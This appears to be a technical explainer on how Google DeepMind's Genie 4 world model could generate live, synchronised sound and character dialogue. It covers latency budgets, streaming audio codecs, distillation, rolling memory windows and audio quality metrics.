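On its product page, Google DeepMind describes Genie 4's audio as "natively generated" and says that Gemini Omni anchors the simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour. These statements support the conclusion that Genie 4 generates its own sound while the world runs, and that its realism comes partly from Gemini Omni, which Google built to generate video. They do not establish that picture and sound influence each other.

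At least three designs would fit the word "native". Genie 4 could denoise picture and sound together, as Veo 3 does. It could also alternate, generating one frame, then the sound for that frame, then the next frame based on both. The chain rule covers this case too:

p(v₁) · p(a₁ | v₁) · p(v₂ | v₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | v₁, a₁, v₂) …

Here the subscripts count frames. Each frame comes before its own sound, but the sound can affect every later frame, so this would still be joint generation. In the remaining design, the model generates sound from the frames but never uses that sound to generate later frames. That would be two-stage generation inside a single product, though a company could still reasonably market it as native.

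Gemini Omni's role makes the first of these designs somewhat more likely. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model that accepts text, images, audio and video and initially produces only video, with image and audio output to follow. Its videos already had sound, so the audio output promised for later is probably sound without video. 9to5Google mentions a demonstration in which a rolling marble makes a convincing noise at each bounce and then rings a bell. *Veo 3.1 Lite*, a Google DeepMind model card from April 2026, states that this smaller video generator is based on Veo 3, so Google was still releasing models with the joint design about six months before Genie 4. The idea that Omni shares that design is an inference from Google's earlier work.

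Gangwar writes that Genie 4 builds on Omni. If Google turned a copy of Omni into a world model, Genie 4 probably inherited Omni's connections between picture and sound. Runway took this approach, training a general audio-video generator to respond in real time. If Google only used Omni's videos as training data, Genie 4 would have learned from examples with well-matched picture and sound, but its own network could have any of the three designs.

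It is hard to tell from the behaviour of Genie 4's characters whether sound influences the picture. If a bartender turned round at the sound of a glass breaking, the sound might have influenced the picture. But the guiding agent, which breaks events into steps, could also have sent Genie 4 a text instruction that a glass breaks and the bartender turns. Picture and sound would then agree because both followed the same text. Jung and colleagues had to use vague prompts to rule out this explanation.

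## How can the sound follow a world that changes as the user acts?

Clip generators such as Veo 3 work on a whole clip at once, which is impossible while the user is still deciding what to do. A live model has to generate each moment within a few hundredths of a second, using only what has already happened, and it cannot change a sound the user has already heard. Researchers have published methods for each part of this problem, and a few systems from 2026 combine them. Google has published little about which of these methods Genie 4 uses.

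### Why a clip generator cannot run live

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the pictures in a clip of n steps, a₁, …, aₙ the matching slices of sound, and c the prompt. A clip generator with joint generation draws everything together from

p(v₁, …, vₙ, a₁, …, aₙ | c)

Every denoising pass covers all n steps, so the first picture is not ready until the last one is. The formula also has no place for the user, who can only write the prompt and wait. A world model has to generate step k from

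p(vₖ, aₖ | v₁, …, vₖ₋₁, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, u₁, …, uₖ)

where u₁, …, uₖ are the user's actions up to that step. (The prompt still counts, but the formula leaves it out.) Researchers call this causal generation, because nothing in it depends on the future. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview from May 2026, Genie's research lead Jack Parker-Holder called the model "more of a language model than a classic video model" for this reason.

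*Astra* (2025), which describes a research world model of the same name, defines a world model by its ability to respond to any action at any moment. In Astra, a small network converts each action into numbers of the same form as the video latents, and these numbers steer the denoising of the next piece of video.

Generating one-second clips back to back would not solve the problem, because the sound would lag behind the user's actions. If the user kicks a bottle a tenth of a second into a clip, that clip is already complete, so the kick can affect only the next one, 0.9 seconds later. The real delay would be longer, because the model has to start generating the next clip before the current one ends. If each clip were also generated independently, the wind's pitch and the speaker's voice would change every second.

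### The time budget

At 24 frames per second, a frame lasts 41.7 milliseconds. Genie 4's audio sampling rate is unknown, but if it matches the 48,000 samples per second of Runway's GWM Worlds 2, each frame needs 2,000 samples per channel.

Google's *Release notes* for the Gemini API list a sample rate of 48,000 samples a second for the music generator Lyria 3 and 44,100 for its successor, Lyria 3.5. The lower rate would be awkward for a world model running at 24 frames a second, because each frame would need 1,837.5 samples, and the boundaries of frames and samples would line up only at every second frame.

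Latency is usually much longer than one frame because a key press passes through several stages before its result reaches the user. In the same interview, Parker-Holder said that in Genie 3, the key press travels over the network to a cluster of Google's AI chips, which sends back a frame. The times below are invented to show how the stages add up.

| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Key press travels to the data centre | 30 |
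| Wait until the next frame begins | 20 |
| Denoise picture and sound | 40 |
| Decode the latents | 15 |
| Compress the result and send it back | 45 |
| Hold it in a buffer on the user's device | 60 |
| Total | 210 |

The total processing time for a frame can exceed 41.7 milliseconds because different processors can work on successive frames at the same time. But a single processor that needed 50 milliseconds to denoise each frame would fall further behind with each one.

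The buffer is a small reserve of picture and sound that the user's device has received but not yet played. If the network delays a delivery by 50 milliseconds, the device plays from the reserve and the user notices nothing. The buffer also adds 60 milliseconds of delay to every response. Google Cloud tells developers who use Gemini Live that low latency and natural interruption depend on managing such buffers carefully.

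Sound needs this protection more than pictures do. When a frame is late, the previous one stays on the screen. But if a loudspeaker falls silent for one frame (41.7 milliseconds) in the middle of a note, the listener hears a click when the wave stops and another when it restarts. Repeating the last slice of sound doesn't solve the problem, because a 440 Hz note completes 18⅓ cycles per frame, so the wave jumps by a third of a cycle where the copy begins. Listeners can detect gaps of a few milliseconds in steady noise, about a tenth of a frame. Software can disguise a short gap by extending and fading the wave, but it can't supply the next word of a sentence. When time runs short, it is therefore better to drop a frame than to interrupt the sound.

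### Short and long chunks

A model can generate sound in chunks of any length, and the length affects how fast the model responds and how well it can plan.

| Chunk length | Samples per channel at 48,000 a second | Average wait before an action can count | What fits into one chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 960 | 10 milliseconds | A click |
| 200 milliseconds | 9,600 | 100 milliseconds | A syllable |
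| 2 seconds | 96,000 | 1 second | A bar of music at 120 beats a minute |

The waits are half a chunk, because an action comes on average halfway through one. Generation and transport come on top.

In a two-second chunk, the model can generate a whole bar at once, so it can shape the melody to lead to the final note. In a 20-millisecond chunk, it can only continue what earlier chunks began. Access to a long stretch of past sound keeps the key and tempo steady, but it doesn't determine where the phrase is going. Very short chunks also take more compute. With four denoising steps per chunk, 20-millisecond chunks need 200 runs of the network every second, which leaves 5 milliseconds for each run, compared with 500 milliseconds for two-second chunks.

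The best chunk length depends on the sound. Users won't notice if the sound of rain changes a second late, but they will notice a footstep that is delayed that long. A developer who generates music and footsteps separately can give each its own chunk length, but a single model that generates the finished mix has to use chunks short enough for the footsteps. It then has to keep the music coherent by other means.

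### Streaming codecs

Even if a model generates latents quickly, the audio codec can delay the sound. Many codecs reconstruct each moment of the waveform from samples both before and after it. For example, a smoothing filter that averages samples 99, 100 and 101 to get a value for sample 100 has to wait for sample 101. A causal filter averages samples 98, 99 and 100 instead, so it can output the value as soon as sample 100 arrives. Streaming codecs are built from networks that use only causal filters.

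*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) presented EnCodec, one well-known example. Its streaming version processes audio at 24,000 samples per second and turns every 320 samples into one latent, which gives 75 latents per second, each covering 13.3 milliseconds. At 24 frames per second, a video frame would span just over three latents, so the codec adds about a third of a frame to the delay.

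If each latent covers more time, the generator has fewer latents to produce per second, but the minimum delay increases because the decoder can't output any part of a slice before its latent exists. In a world model that takes no live sound as input, the decoder has to be fast but the encoder doesn't, because developers use the encoder only in training, to convert recorded soundtracks into latents.

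### From many steps to few

Developers usually make a fast causal model by converting a slow model that works on whole clips, rather than training one from scratch. The conversion involves two changes.

In one change, developers block the model's access to future pieces by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The model then has to learn to work without information it used to rely on.

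The other change reduces the number of denoising steps, but simply skipping steps does not work well. If a click is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the guess with the smallest squared error is 0, which is no click. A model with fifty steps can move towards one of the two values early and reach it in later steps, but a model with one step outputs the average, which also makes crisp sounds dull.

Distillation avoids this by training a fast model, the student, to reproduce the results of the slow one, the teacher. In distribution matching, a widely used form, developers estimate how typical each result is of the teacher and of the student, then adjust the student so that the two estimates match. Silence where the teacher always produces a click counts as a serious error, even though silence is the safest guess under squared error.

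*LiveAudio* (2026) describes a system that applies both changes to sound. The starting point is a model that adds a soundtrack to a complete video. Gradual causal fine-tuning and distillation convert it into one that generates sound block by block while the video plays. Each block depends only on video that has already played and needs only a few denoising steps. On one Nvidia A100 processor, the first sound is ready after 143 milliseconds, about three and a half frames at 24 frames a second. The real-time factor is 0.79, so ten seconds of sound take 7.9 seconds to generate.

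In tests on VGGSound, a collection of short YouTube clips, LiveAudio beat earlier streaming systems in quality and synchronisation. It also synchronised sound with video better than the model it was derived from, which is surprising because that model could use the whole clip. The extra training may explain this, but the result still suggests that synchronisation doesn't have to get worse when a model can't see later frames. However, VGGSound consists of real recordings, and the drifting, slightly wrong images in a generated world are harder to match with sound.

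In a live world, LiveAudio would be the second stage of two-stage generation and would have the drawbacks of that design. It would also keep an A100 busy 79% of the time, so the picture model would need its own processor.

*StreamAvatar* (2025) uses the same method in the opposite direction, generating a person who talks or listens in response to sound. It also trains a whole-clip teacher, then distills it into a real-time causal model. For generating picture and sound together, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite OmniForcing in *EchoWM*. OmniForcing converts a joint audio-video diffusion model into a streaming one and keeps the sound and picture synchronized.

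### Training on the model's own output

A causal model can perform well in training and still fail after half a minute of use, because it ordinarily trains by continuing real recordings but in use must continue its own output, including any errors. If each new chunk comes out 1% quieter than the sound before it, the error is negligible in training, where every example starts from a real recording at the right volume. In use the errors multiply, and after 60 chunks the sound has fallen to 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of its original amplitude, a drop of about 5 decibels that a listener would easily notice.

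Something similar happens to pictures. Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, a help page written for Genie 3, lists streams that get darker over time as a known issue. Google doesn't explain the cause there, but one would expect gradual darkening from small errors that build on each other. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also wrote that generating video frame by frame is generally harder than generating an entire video because inaccuracies accumulate.

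*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the model generate each training video chunk by chunk from its own earlier chunks. The researchers then score the whole video with distribution matching. If the picture darkens towards the end, the score gets worse, and training corrects the behaviour that caused it. Running the full model for every training example would normally take too much memory, so they use only four denoising steps and send corrections back through one step per chunk.

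Huang and colleagues started from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, a silent video generator, which took well over a minute to deliver a five-second clip. The converted model delivered its first frames in less than a second and generated about 17 frames a second on one Nvidia H100. That frame rate is still below Genie 4's 24 frames a second, and the video has a lower resolution and no sound. The researchers acknowledged that quality still declines in videos much longer than those the model generated in training. Self Forcing therefore delays drift, but a model trained by generating five-second videos may still drift after sixty seconds.

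The method could also apply to sound. For example, a model could generate a minute of speech in training and lose points if the voice changed. Google DeepMind has not stated whether it trained Genie 4 this way. It credits a Zhengqi Li among the model's core contributors, and the second author of *Self Forcing* has the same name. If they are the same person, the team knew the method well, but that doesn't establish that they used it.

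### Live music models

Music is the hardest kind of sound to generate in short chunks. *Live Music Models* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Lyria Team, gives a detailed design for Magenta RealTime, an open model that generates music continuously while a user changes its instructions. It produces stereo sound at 48,000 samples a second in two-second chunks, and bases each chunk on the previous ten seconds of its own music.

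The codec divides the sound into 25 slices a second and describes each slice with 16 tokens. A two-second chunk therefore takes 25 × 2 × 16 = 800 tokens, which a transformer generates in order. The user steers with written descriptions or short recordings, and the system converts each into a list of numbers that represents a style. The user can also blend styles, for example by setting a mixture of 70% piano and 30% techno, then changing the balance gradually while the music plays.

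On a free cloud processor, the model generates two seconds of music in about 1.25 seconds. This is fast enough to play without gaps, but a change of style can take two seconds or more to be heard. A musician can work with this delay by making changes early. In a simulated world, the delay would be acceptable for a score that darkens as the user enters a forest, but not for the saxophone player in Google DeepMind's demonstration, whose notes have to match his finger movements.

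Magenta RealTime also shows that a music model can work with little past audio. Ten seconds is enough to continue a rhythm or a chord progression, but too short for a song with verses and a returning chorus, which the model cannot plan by itself.

### World models that generate sound

Most interactive world models adopted causal generation before they had sound. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) traces this development from GameNGen, which used diffusion to generate each frame of a game from past frames and actions, to a later version of Matrix-Game, which generates video in chunks with only a few denoising steps. Zhang and colleagues compared the reported abilities of seven interactive world models. Six, including Genie 3, were silent. The seventh, Happy Oyster, generated environmental sound and music, but its developers did not report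 speech.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, EchoWM, from August 2026, comes close to Genie 4's published description. It generates 720p video with environmental sound, music and speech while a user moves through the scene. The user can look and move but, unlike in Genie 4, cannot make arbitrary changes. EchoWM converts every key press or camera movement into a path through space, with three numbers for position and three for rotation. This format can describe a walker's view or a camera that follows a car.

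EchoWM needed videos with rich sound and precise records of movement, and few sources have both. General Internet video has natural sound but no record of which controls were pressed. Scenes made with Unreal Engine, a game engine, have exact camera positions but no natural sound. So the researchers also recorded existing games while scripts controlled the characters, and saved the commands together with the stereo soundtrack, including dialogue, footsteps and collisions.

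In these recordings, a player's commands did not always match the character's movement. A character who walks against a wall receives the command "forward" but does not move. Zhang and colleagues kept records of both the commands and the actual movement, and trained EchoWM on the movement. This also matters for sound, because a model that linked footsteps to the key press would keep adding them while the character stood still.

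They trained EchoWM in four stages:

1. The model learns to generate picture and sound together.
2. The researchers freeze the main network and train only a small added part that handles movement.
3. They train both parts together, slowly, on a balanced selection of the data.
4. The model practises continuing its own pictures and sound, as in Self Forcing.

Freezing the network in the second stage presumably also keeps its sound from degrading, because the data with the most precise movement include the silent scenes from Unreal Engine. Zhang and colleagues report first place on the WBench Navigation benchmark, and sound and speech that stay synchronised over long sequences. They do not claim in their abstract that EchoWM runs in real time. Runway's GWM Worlds 2 does run in real time, so it is closer to Genie 4 in speed, but there is a more detailed public account of EchoWM's training.

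Other systems focus on a character who responds to the user. The survey describes Wan-Streamer, for example, as a model that keeps recent video and audio in its context and reacts to events as they arrive. It is used mainly for conversation, which has different timing requirements from walking through a world.

### Genie 4's response times

凤凰网 reports a keyboard delay of about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast network and a delay of about one to two seconds for typed changes to the scene. Control becomes noticeably jerky if a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to travel to the data centre and back. All three figures come from Google's implementation guide by way of Unite.AI, so they are third-hand, but they are specific enough that a misunderstanding is unlikely. Google DeepMind's product page gives no response times.

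The keyboard figure refers to the picture, and there is no separate figure for sound. If Genie 4 generates sound frame by frame, sound and picture should respond together. If it generates sound in longer chunks, the sound could respond later. A user would notice this most when stopping. With a half-second delay, somebody walking at two steps a second would see up to one more step after releasing the key. If the sound lagged further behind, footsteps would continue after the feet had stopped.

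The network accounts for part of the delay. If a round trip on the fast connection takes 30 milliseconds, a response after 0.2 seconds leaves 170 milliseconds, or about four frames, for generation, compression and buffering. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, the same system would respond after 0.32 seconds. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 12,000 kilometres away takes at least 120 milliseconds, and real routes are slower. With servers only in the United States, users in much of Asia and Australia are therefore close to the limit or beyond it.

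Jerky controls suggest that the delay varies by more than the buffer can absorb, which is common on long routes. A constant delay would only make the controls sluggish. Google could enlarge the buffer to smooth out the variation, but this would slow the response for everyone.

Typed changes probably take longer because the guiding agent first has to read the instruction and write its own instruction. A delay of one to two seconds, or 24 to 48 frames, is fine for "it starts to rain" but too long for "the glass breaks now" if the user wants the crash at an exact moment.

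### What the rolling window forgets

The rolling window that 凤凰网 reports for Genie 4 makes sense given how little time the model has for each frame. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote of Genie 3 that the model has to take account of a growing history several times a second. Google's billing rules, which count 240 tokens per frame with its sound, give a rough idea of the scale. The model's internal units may differ from the billing units, but if they matched, a two-minute session would produce 691,200 tokens. For the last frame, the model would have to compare 240 new tokens with nearly all of these in the same 41.7 milliseconds it had for the first. A ten-second window would limit the past tokens to 57,600.

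The length of Genie 4's window is unknown, but Genie 3's visual memory reached back up to one minute. If Genie 4 kept sound for equally long, a tune that played from 0:05 to 0:15 would start to leave the window at 1:05 and be gone by 1:15. After that, the model could still play something similar, but it would reproduce the same tune only by chance. According to 凤凰网, Google's documentation limits sessions to 120 seconds and describes visual coherence as best in the first 45 to 90 seconds, which also helps explain why published figures for scene length differ. In a 120-second session, a one-minute window would lose only some of the voices and melodies that might return.

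Developers can preserve older material in several ways. EchoWM permanently keeps the beginning of a session, along with the most recent chunks, and summarizes everything in between. Suppose a system kept the first two seconds and the latest twenty. A narrator who spoke in the first second would keep her voice throughout. A shopkeeper who spoke only between the tenth and fifteenth seconds would drop out of the recent audio after 35 seconds, and his voice would then depend on how much of it the summary preserved.

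Other systems search their history for relevant moments. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that index past views by camera position, so that a user who returns to a red door gets the stored view of it. Indexing by position could also work for the sound of a fountain, which always comes from the same place. It works less well for a person who has walked elsewhere, and a melody has no position. Searching also takes time, which is why Zhang and colleagues avoided it.

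*Video = World + Event Stream* (2026) describes a design that stores the scene, the background sound, and the character's identity and timbre (the quality that makes a voice recognisable) as permanent settings. Speech and actions arrive as a stream of events. A voice can return after any length of silence because it doesn't depend on the window. Users can add characters during a Genie 4 session, so a similar system would have to create and store a new voice for each one.

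This would not bring back a melody, because a melody is a particular sequence of notes, not just a timbre. Recovering it would require storing the notes or the sound itself. The guiding agent could keep a written record, since it already steers Genie 4 with text, but ordinary descriptions leave out the details needed to reproduce a particular tune or voice. Prompts such as "a slow waltz on a saxophone" or "an old woman with a hoarse voice" would produce a different waltz or a different old woman's voice.

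## How do the characters converse?

Genie 4's characters can speak to each other and to the user, who can reply only by typing. The guiding agent steers the scene with written instructions. Google has described this only in outline, so it is unclear whether the agent or Genie 4 writes the characters' lines, where their voices come from, and how their lip movements match the words.

### What counts as dialogue

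The term "interactive dialogue" covers several abilities that require different information. Two passengers can chat on a railway platform without any input from the user. A passenger who cries out when a suitcase falls must respond to recent images or sound. To answer a user's question, a character also needs the user's words.

The "Character" in a Genie prompt is the main subject, which need not be a person. In several of Google DeepMind's examples, a part labelled "Environment" sets the scene and a part labelled "Character" describes a subject such as a rowboat, a stream of pink satin or a watermelon. One prompt does use a person, an audience member at the Royal Opera House just after a show. According to Google's help page, Project Genie has asked for the same two descriptions since before Genie 4, and the user can then steer the character with the keyboard. A user who types "say good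 evening" might therefore hear their own character speak instead of the stranger in front of it, unless the instruction names the speaker.

### Typed text and key presses

The same help page lists the W, A, S and D keys for moving, the space bar for jumping or rising, and the arrow keys for turning the camera. Google lists no microphone there or among the controls for the Genie 4 demonstrations, which supports 凤凰网's report that the model takes no live audio. This is good evidence that users could not talk to a character aloud in late November 2026.

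Project Genie also has a new agent that helps users build worlds through conversation, overfeed.news reports. The agent is an assistant rather than a character in the world.

Developers could get around the missing microphone by running speech recognition in their own software and sending Genie 4 the transcript. The character would then receive the words without the tone, so "how kind of you" would read the same whether the user was sincere or sarcastic.

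Genie 4 also cannot search the web, according to 凤凰网. A railway inspector in a generated station can confidently state a departure time, but the time will be invented unless the developer's software looks up the real one and includes it in the text.

### How the guiding agent steers a scene

The guiding agent is Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to 郑佳美 (2026), who analysed the launch in *拉爆游戏引擎？* for the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网. It observes the picture, divides a task into steps and adjusts the plan according to what happens. In Google DeepMind's demonstration of a Japanese station, an inspector stands close to the camera. Suppose the user types "Ask the inspector when the red train leaves." The loop might then run as follows:

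1. The agent looks at recent frames and sees that the inspector is facing away.
2. It plans three steps: he turns around, he answers, he points at the train.
3. It sends Genie 4 a text instruction for the first step.
4. It checks the new frames. If he has not turned, it rewords the instruction, and if he has, it sends the next one.
5. If the user walks off in the middle of the answer, it drops the pointing and has him call after the user instead.

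The instruction becomes one more condition on what Genie 4 generates. With the symbols used earlier for picture, sound and user actions, and with sₖ for the instruction in force at step k, the model draws from

p(vₖ, aₖ | v₁, …, vₖ₋₁, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, u₁, …, uₖ, sₖ)

The text makes some continuations more likely but does not move objects directly, as a command in a game engine would. It also has to affect the right part of the scene. For example, when the inspector turns around, the other passengers should carry on as before.

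Google DeepMind has also tried this method in robotics, with Gemini 4 Argon as the planner. Argon writes a detailed plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text input (captions) while it renders the simulation. In the demonstration 郑佳美 describes, a simulated Apollo humanoid robot plays checkers, and new captions arrive between stretches of generated video, so nobody has to plan the whole sequence in advance. After the robot picks up a piece, the next caption has to change where the arm goes without disturbing the grip or the other pieces. A line of dialogue could reach a character the same way. DeepMind has not disclosed how the captions enter the network.

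The two models work at different speeds, so instructions can be out of date when they arrive. If the agent takes 0.8 seconds to look and write, Genie 4 generates 19 frames in that time. In 郑佳美's example, a motorcycle approaching a red light may already be in the junction by the time an instruction to slow down takes effect. The article suggests labelling each instruction with the time of the observation it was based on and the conditions under which it still applies. An instruction for the inspector to point at the train could then lapse if the train had already left. It is not known whether Google does this.

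Checking the result is hard. A pipette that dips towards a plate and rises again may not have released any liquid, and 郑佳美 argues that an agent should treat such a step as unconfirmed until it has more evidence. Speech poses the same problem, because an agent can see from the inspector's moving lips that he spoke, but not what he said. The agent 郑佳美 describes watches the picture, and if it receives no sound, it cannot notice that he garbled the time or gave the wrong one.

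Gemini's plan may also appear to work only because the caption says it does. If the caption describes the robot placing a piece correctly, Genie 4 may draw a correct placement to match the text. 郑佳美 proposes running the same scene twice with one action changed and comparing the outcomes. The test would also work for conversation. If a guard opens the gate both for a user who argues well and for one who types nonsense, the plan decided the outcome, not the user's words.

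### Who chooses the words?

A user can write a character's line in full, such as by typing that the inspector says "ten past four". But if the user types only the question, either the guiding agent or Genie 4 has to compose the inspector's answer.

One advantage of the agent is that Gemini models are built to answer questions. Another is that text takes few tokens to store. A hundred words of conversation take roughly 130 tokens, fewer than the 240 that Google bills for a single frame. The agent could therefore keep everything the characters have said in a two-minute session, even after the sound has left Genie 4's rolling window. The disadvantage is delay, because a character can't start answering until the agent has written the answer.

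Genie 4 could also compose the words itself. A model trained on videos of people talking learns to produce speech and can do so without a script, but making that speech meaningful is harder. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in Moshi, a conversational speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, by having it predict the text of its own speech slightly ahead of the sound. This method, which they call Inner Monologue, markedly improved the language. A world model could do something similar, since Runway's GWM Worlds 2 already includes text tokens alongside picture and sound in every frame.

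DeepMind states that Gemini interprets prompts and makes plans behind the scenes. Gemini could write the complete answer, or it could send only "the inspector answers the question" and leave the wording to Genie 4. 凤凰网 lists a separate price for text output, so the service writes some text that developers pay for, but that text may be plans rather than dialogue.

It seems most likely that the agent writes answers to the user and Genie 4 generates crowd chatter, where the exact words hardly matter. Timing can partly test this. If the user's key press knocks over a suitcase and a passenger comments on it within half a second, the agent probably had no time to write the comment. A slower comment would prove little, because either the agent or Genie 4 could have produced it.

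### What fixes a character's voice?

The inspector's voice needs a pitch, accent and timbre when he first speaks. Genie 4 may infer these from the scene, so that a man of sixty in a Japanese station gets an older man's voice. This would need no extra components, but it may not work reliably, because Jung and colleagues found that picture and sound matched poorly when prompts were vague, and their tests included speakers.

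The guiding agent could reduce this problem by describing the voice in its instructions, for example as "an older man, hoarse, speaking quietly". If it repeated the description each time the character spoke, he would keep the same type of voice, though not necessarily the same voice.

A stored voice would be more reliable. Many speech synthesisers represent a speaker as a fixed list of numbers, computed from a short recording, and use that list whenever the speaker talks. Genie 4 could save such a list when a character first speaks. It would also need to link the list to the right character on screen, which is difficult when a crowd moves and the model doesn't store objects permanently.

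Défossez and colleagues instead used training to keep Moshi's voice consistent. They generated many synthetic conversations in which Moshi always had the same actor's voice and the other speaker's voice varied. This works for an assistant with a single identity but not for a world where users can add any character.

Users apparently cannot provide a voice sample. 凤凰网 gives text and reference images as the ways to start a world, and the input prices it lists cover only those. Google has not explained which of the other methods it uses. Someone with access could test for a stored voice by having a character say a sentence, keeping him silent for 90 seconds, and then having him repeat it. A clear change in his voice would be evidence against a stored one.

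### What keeps lips and speech together?

Lips often move before the sound they produce. To say "past", for example, the inspector has to close his lips before releasing the p. If he closes them a twelfth of a second before the release, the closure appears two frames before the sound. A model that generates frame by frame therefore has to select the word before any of it is audible.

Keeping picture and sound in sync is easier if the agent has written out the line, because both can follow the same words and the model only has to determine when each word falls. If Genie 4 generates the words as it goes, its internal state has to carry the choice of the next word from one frame to the next.

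Text alone cannot provide the timing. The line "ten past four" might take one second or two, and may begin before or after the inspector has finished turning. In a joint design, the video and audio can influence each other's timing as the model generates them. The alternating design, in which each frame precedes its own slice of sound, could also work, because closed lips in one frame make a p more likely in the sound that follows. If Genie 4 shares the imbalance that Rahamim and colleagues found in other joint models, the mouth may influence the voice more than the voice influences the mouth, and a badly drawn mouth could spoil an otherwise clear word.

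Google could instead use a separate speech synthesiser for the voice and then animate the face to match, as StreamAvatar does for a single talking person. DeepMind describes the audio as natively generated, which is evidence against this if the term has its ordinary meaning.

In a conversation between several characters, the model must also move the right character's lips. If two inspectors stand side by side and the instruction reads "the man answers", both might open their mouths, or one might appear to speak while the voice comes from the other. Google DeepMind lists complex interactions among users and multiple independent agents as an unsolved research problem, but does not mention speech specifically.

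### Human timing and speech-to-speech systems

People answer each other quickly. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in everyday conversation in ten languages. The average gap was about 0.2 seconds, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. Levinson and Torreira note in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015) that preparing even a single word takes longer, around 0.6 seconds. So listeners must begin planning an answer while the other person is still talking.

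Moshi came close to this speed in 2024. It processes sound in slices of 80 milliseconds and handles two streams at once, one for the user's voice and one for its own. It keeps processing the user's voice while it speaks, so it can stay silent, talk, or overlap with the user without needing a signal that a turn has ended. Its theoretical latency is 160 milliseconds, one slice for the incoming sound and one for a delay between the parts of its output. Défossez and colleagues measured about 200 milliseconds in practice.

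Gemini 4 Live, Google's December 2026 speech-to-speech system, has a reported latency of 0.39 seconds, about twice the human average but within the range of the languages that Stivers and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough because a system can say "well" quickly and still need time for the rest of the sentence.

Genie 4 takes one to two seconds to apply a typed change, much longer than people take to reply in conversation, and typing adds far more delay. The user also cannot interrupt naturally. A character speaking 2.5 words a second will say another three to five words before the user's "stop" has any effect.

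Developers can't simply give a Genie 4 character the voice of Gemini 4 Live. Genie 4 doesn't accept live audio, so it couldn't match the character's lip movements to that voice. Genie 4's own audio would also play at the same time.

Characters may still converse with each other at a natural pace, because a single caption can describe both turns. For example, a caption could say that a woman asks about the tickets, and her husband pats his pocket and says he has them. Genie 4 can then generate the answer straight after the question, with a pause like those in its training videos. The agent's delay comes before the exchange begins, where the user doesn't notice it.

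### From a typed question to a spoken reply

In the following timeline, the user at the station types the eight-word request to the inspector at 50 words a minute and presses Enter at 0.00 seconds. The inspector replies, "At ten past four, from here." The network and processing times are the invented ones from the earlier key-press example, and the agent is assumed to write the answer.

| Seconds | Event | Basis |
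|---|---|---|
| −9.60 | User starts typing | Assumed typing speed |
| 0.00 | User presses Enter | Start of the count |
| 0.03 | Text reaches the data centre | Assumed |
| 0.83 | Agent finishes its plan and sends the first instruction | Assumed |
| 0.85 | Genie 4 begins a frame that follows the instruction | Assumed |
| 1.01 | User sees the inspector start to turn | Assumed, but within the reported 1 to 2 seconds for typed changes |
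| 1.61 | User hears the first word | Assumes that turning takes 0.6 seconds |
| 2.50 | User presses a key to walk away | Chosen for the example |
| 2.70–3.00 | View begins to move | Reported keyboard delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |
| 3.51 | Earliest moment at which the agent's new plan can show | Assumes another 0.8 seconds for the agent |
| 4.01 | Inspector finishes his sentence | Assumes 2.5 words a second |

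The reply begins 1.61 seconds after the user presses Enter, but more than 11 seconds after they started typing. If the user asked aloud and speech recognition took 0.3 seconds, they would wait 1.91 seconds after finishing the question, about nine times the average gap between turns in human conversation.

When the user walks away, Genie 4 can make the inspector quieter as soon as the view moves, because it receives the key press directly. Any change in what he says takes longer because it depends on the agent, and by 3.51 seconds he has little more than one word left to say.

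## How good is the sound, and how can it be tested?

There is little public evidence about the quality of Genie 4's sound. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the sound is not always accurate but gives no error rates, and detailed hands-on accounts were scarce in early December 2026. Researchers can measure some aspects of sound quality, such as whether a footstep is heard when the foot lands. But they mostly apply these measures to finished clips, so testing whether Genie 4's sound follows a user's actions requires a different method.

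### Google's stated limits and the early reports

Besides inaccurate audio and visual drift, Google DeepMind lists two limits on images that may also apply to sound. Genie 4 cannot reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy, so a user who asks for a particular cathedral may also hear the wrong bells. Clear lettering often appears only if the opening description contains the text. If speech works the same way, a station announcement will be clearest when the user includes its wording in that description.

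The only evaluations DeepMind mentions on the page concern safety. Its demonstrations are weak evidence of quality because editing can remove a long delay or the moment a voice changed.

Press reports from launch week include no independent assessment of the sound, because only trusted testers could use the model then. On 30 October, Popular AI (2026) asked in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* whether the model maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what should come next. The article gives the hypothetical example of a castle that has gained a tower by the time the user comes back around the corner. Sound could change in the same way, so that a fountain sounds different when the user returns to it.

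When Google opened the model to subscribers, it made a more specific promise, that the audio "adapts as the scene unfolds" (quoted in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始*, 2026). To check this, a tester has to change something in the scene and see whether the right sound changes with it.

### Fréchet audio distance

Fréchet audio distance measures how closely a collection of generated sounds resembles a collection of real ones. Kilgour and colleagues introduced it in *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2019) to evaluate software that cleans up music. A pretrained network converts each second or so of sound into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar sounds. The formula compares the two collections of embeddings:

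FAD = ‖μᵣ − μₛ‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

Here μᵣ and μₛ are the average embeddings of the real and synthetic sounds. Σᵣ and Σₛ are their covariance matrices, which describe how much each number in the embeddings varies and which numbers vary together. The operation tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The distance is the squared gap between the averages plus a penalty for a difference between the covariances, and lower is better.

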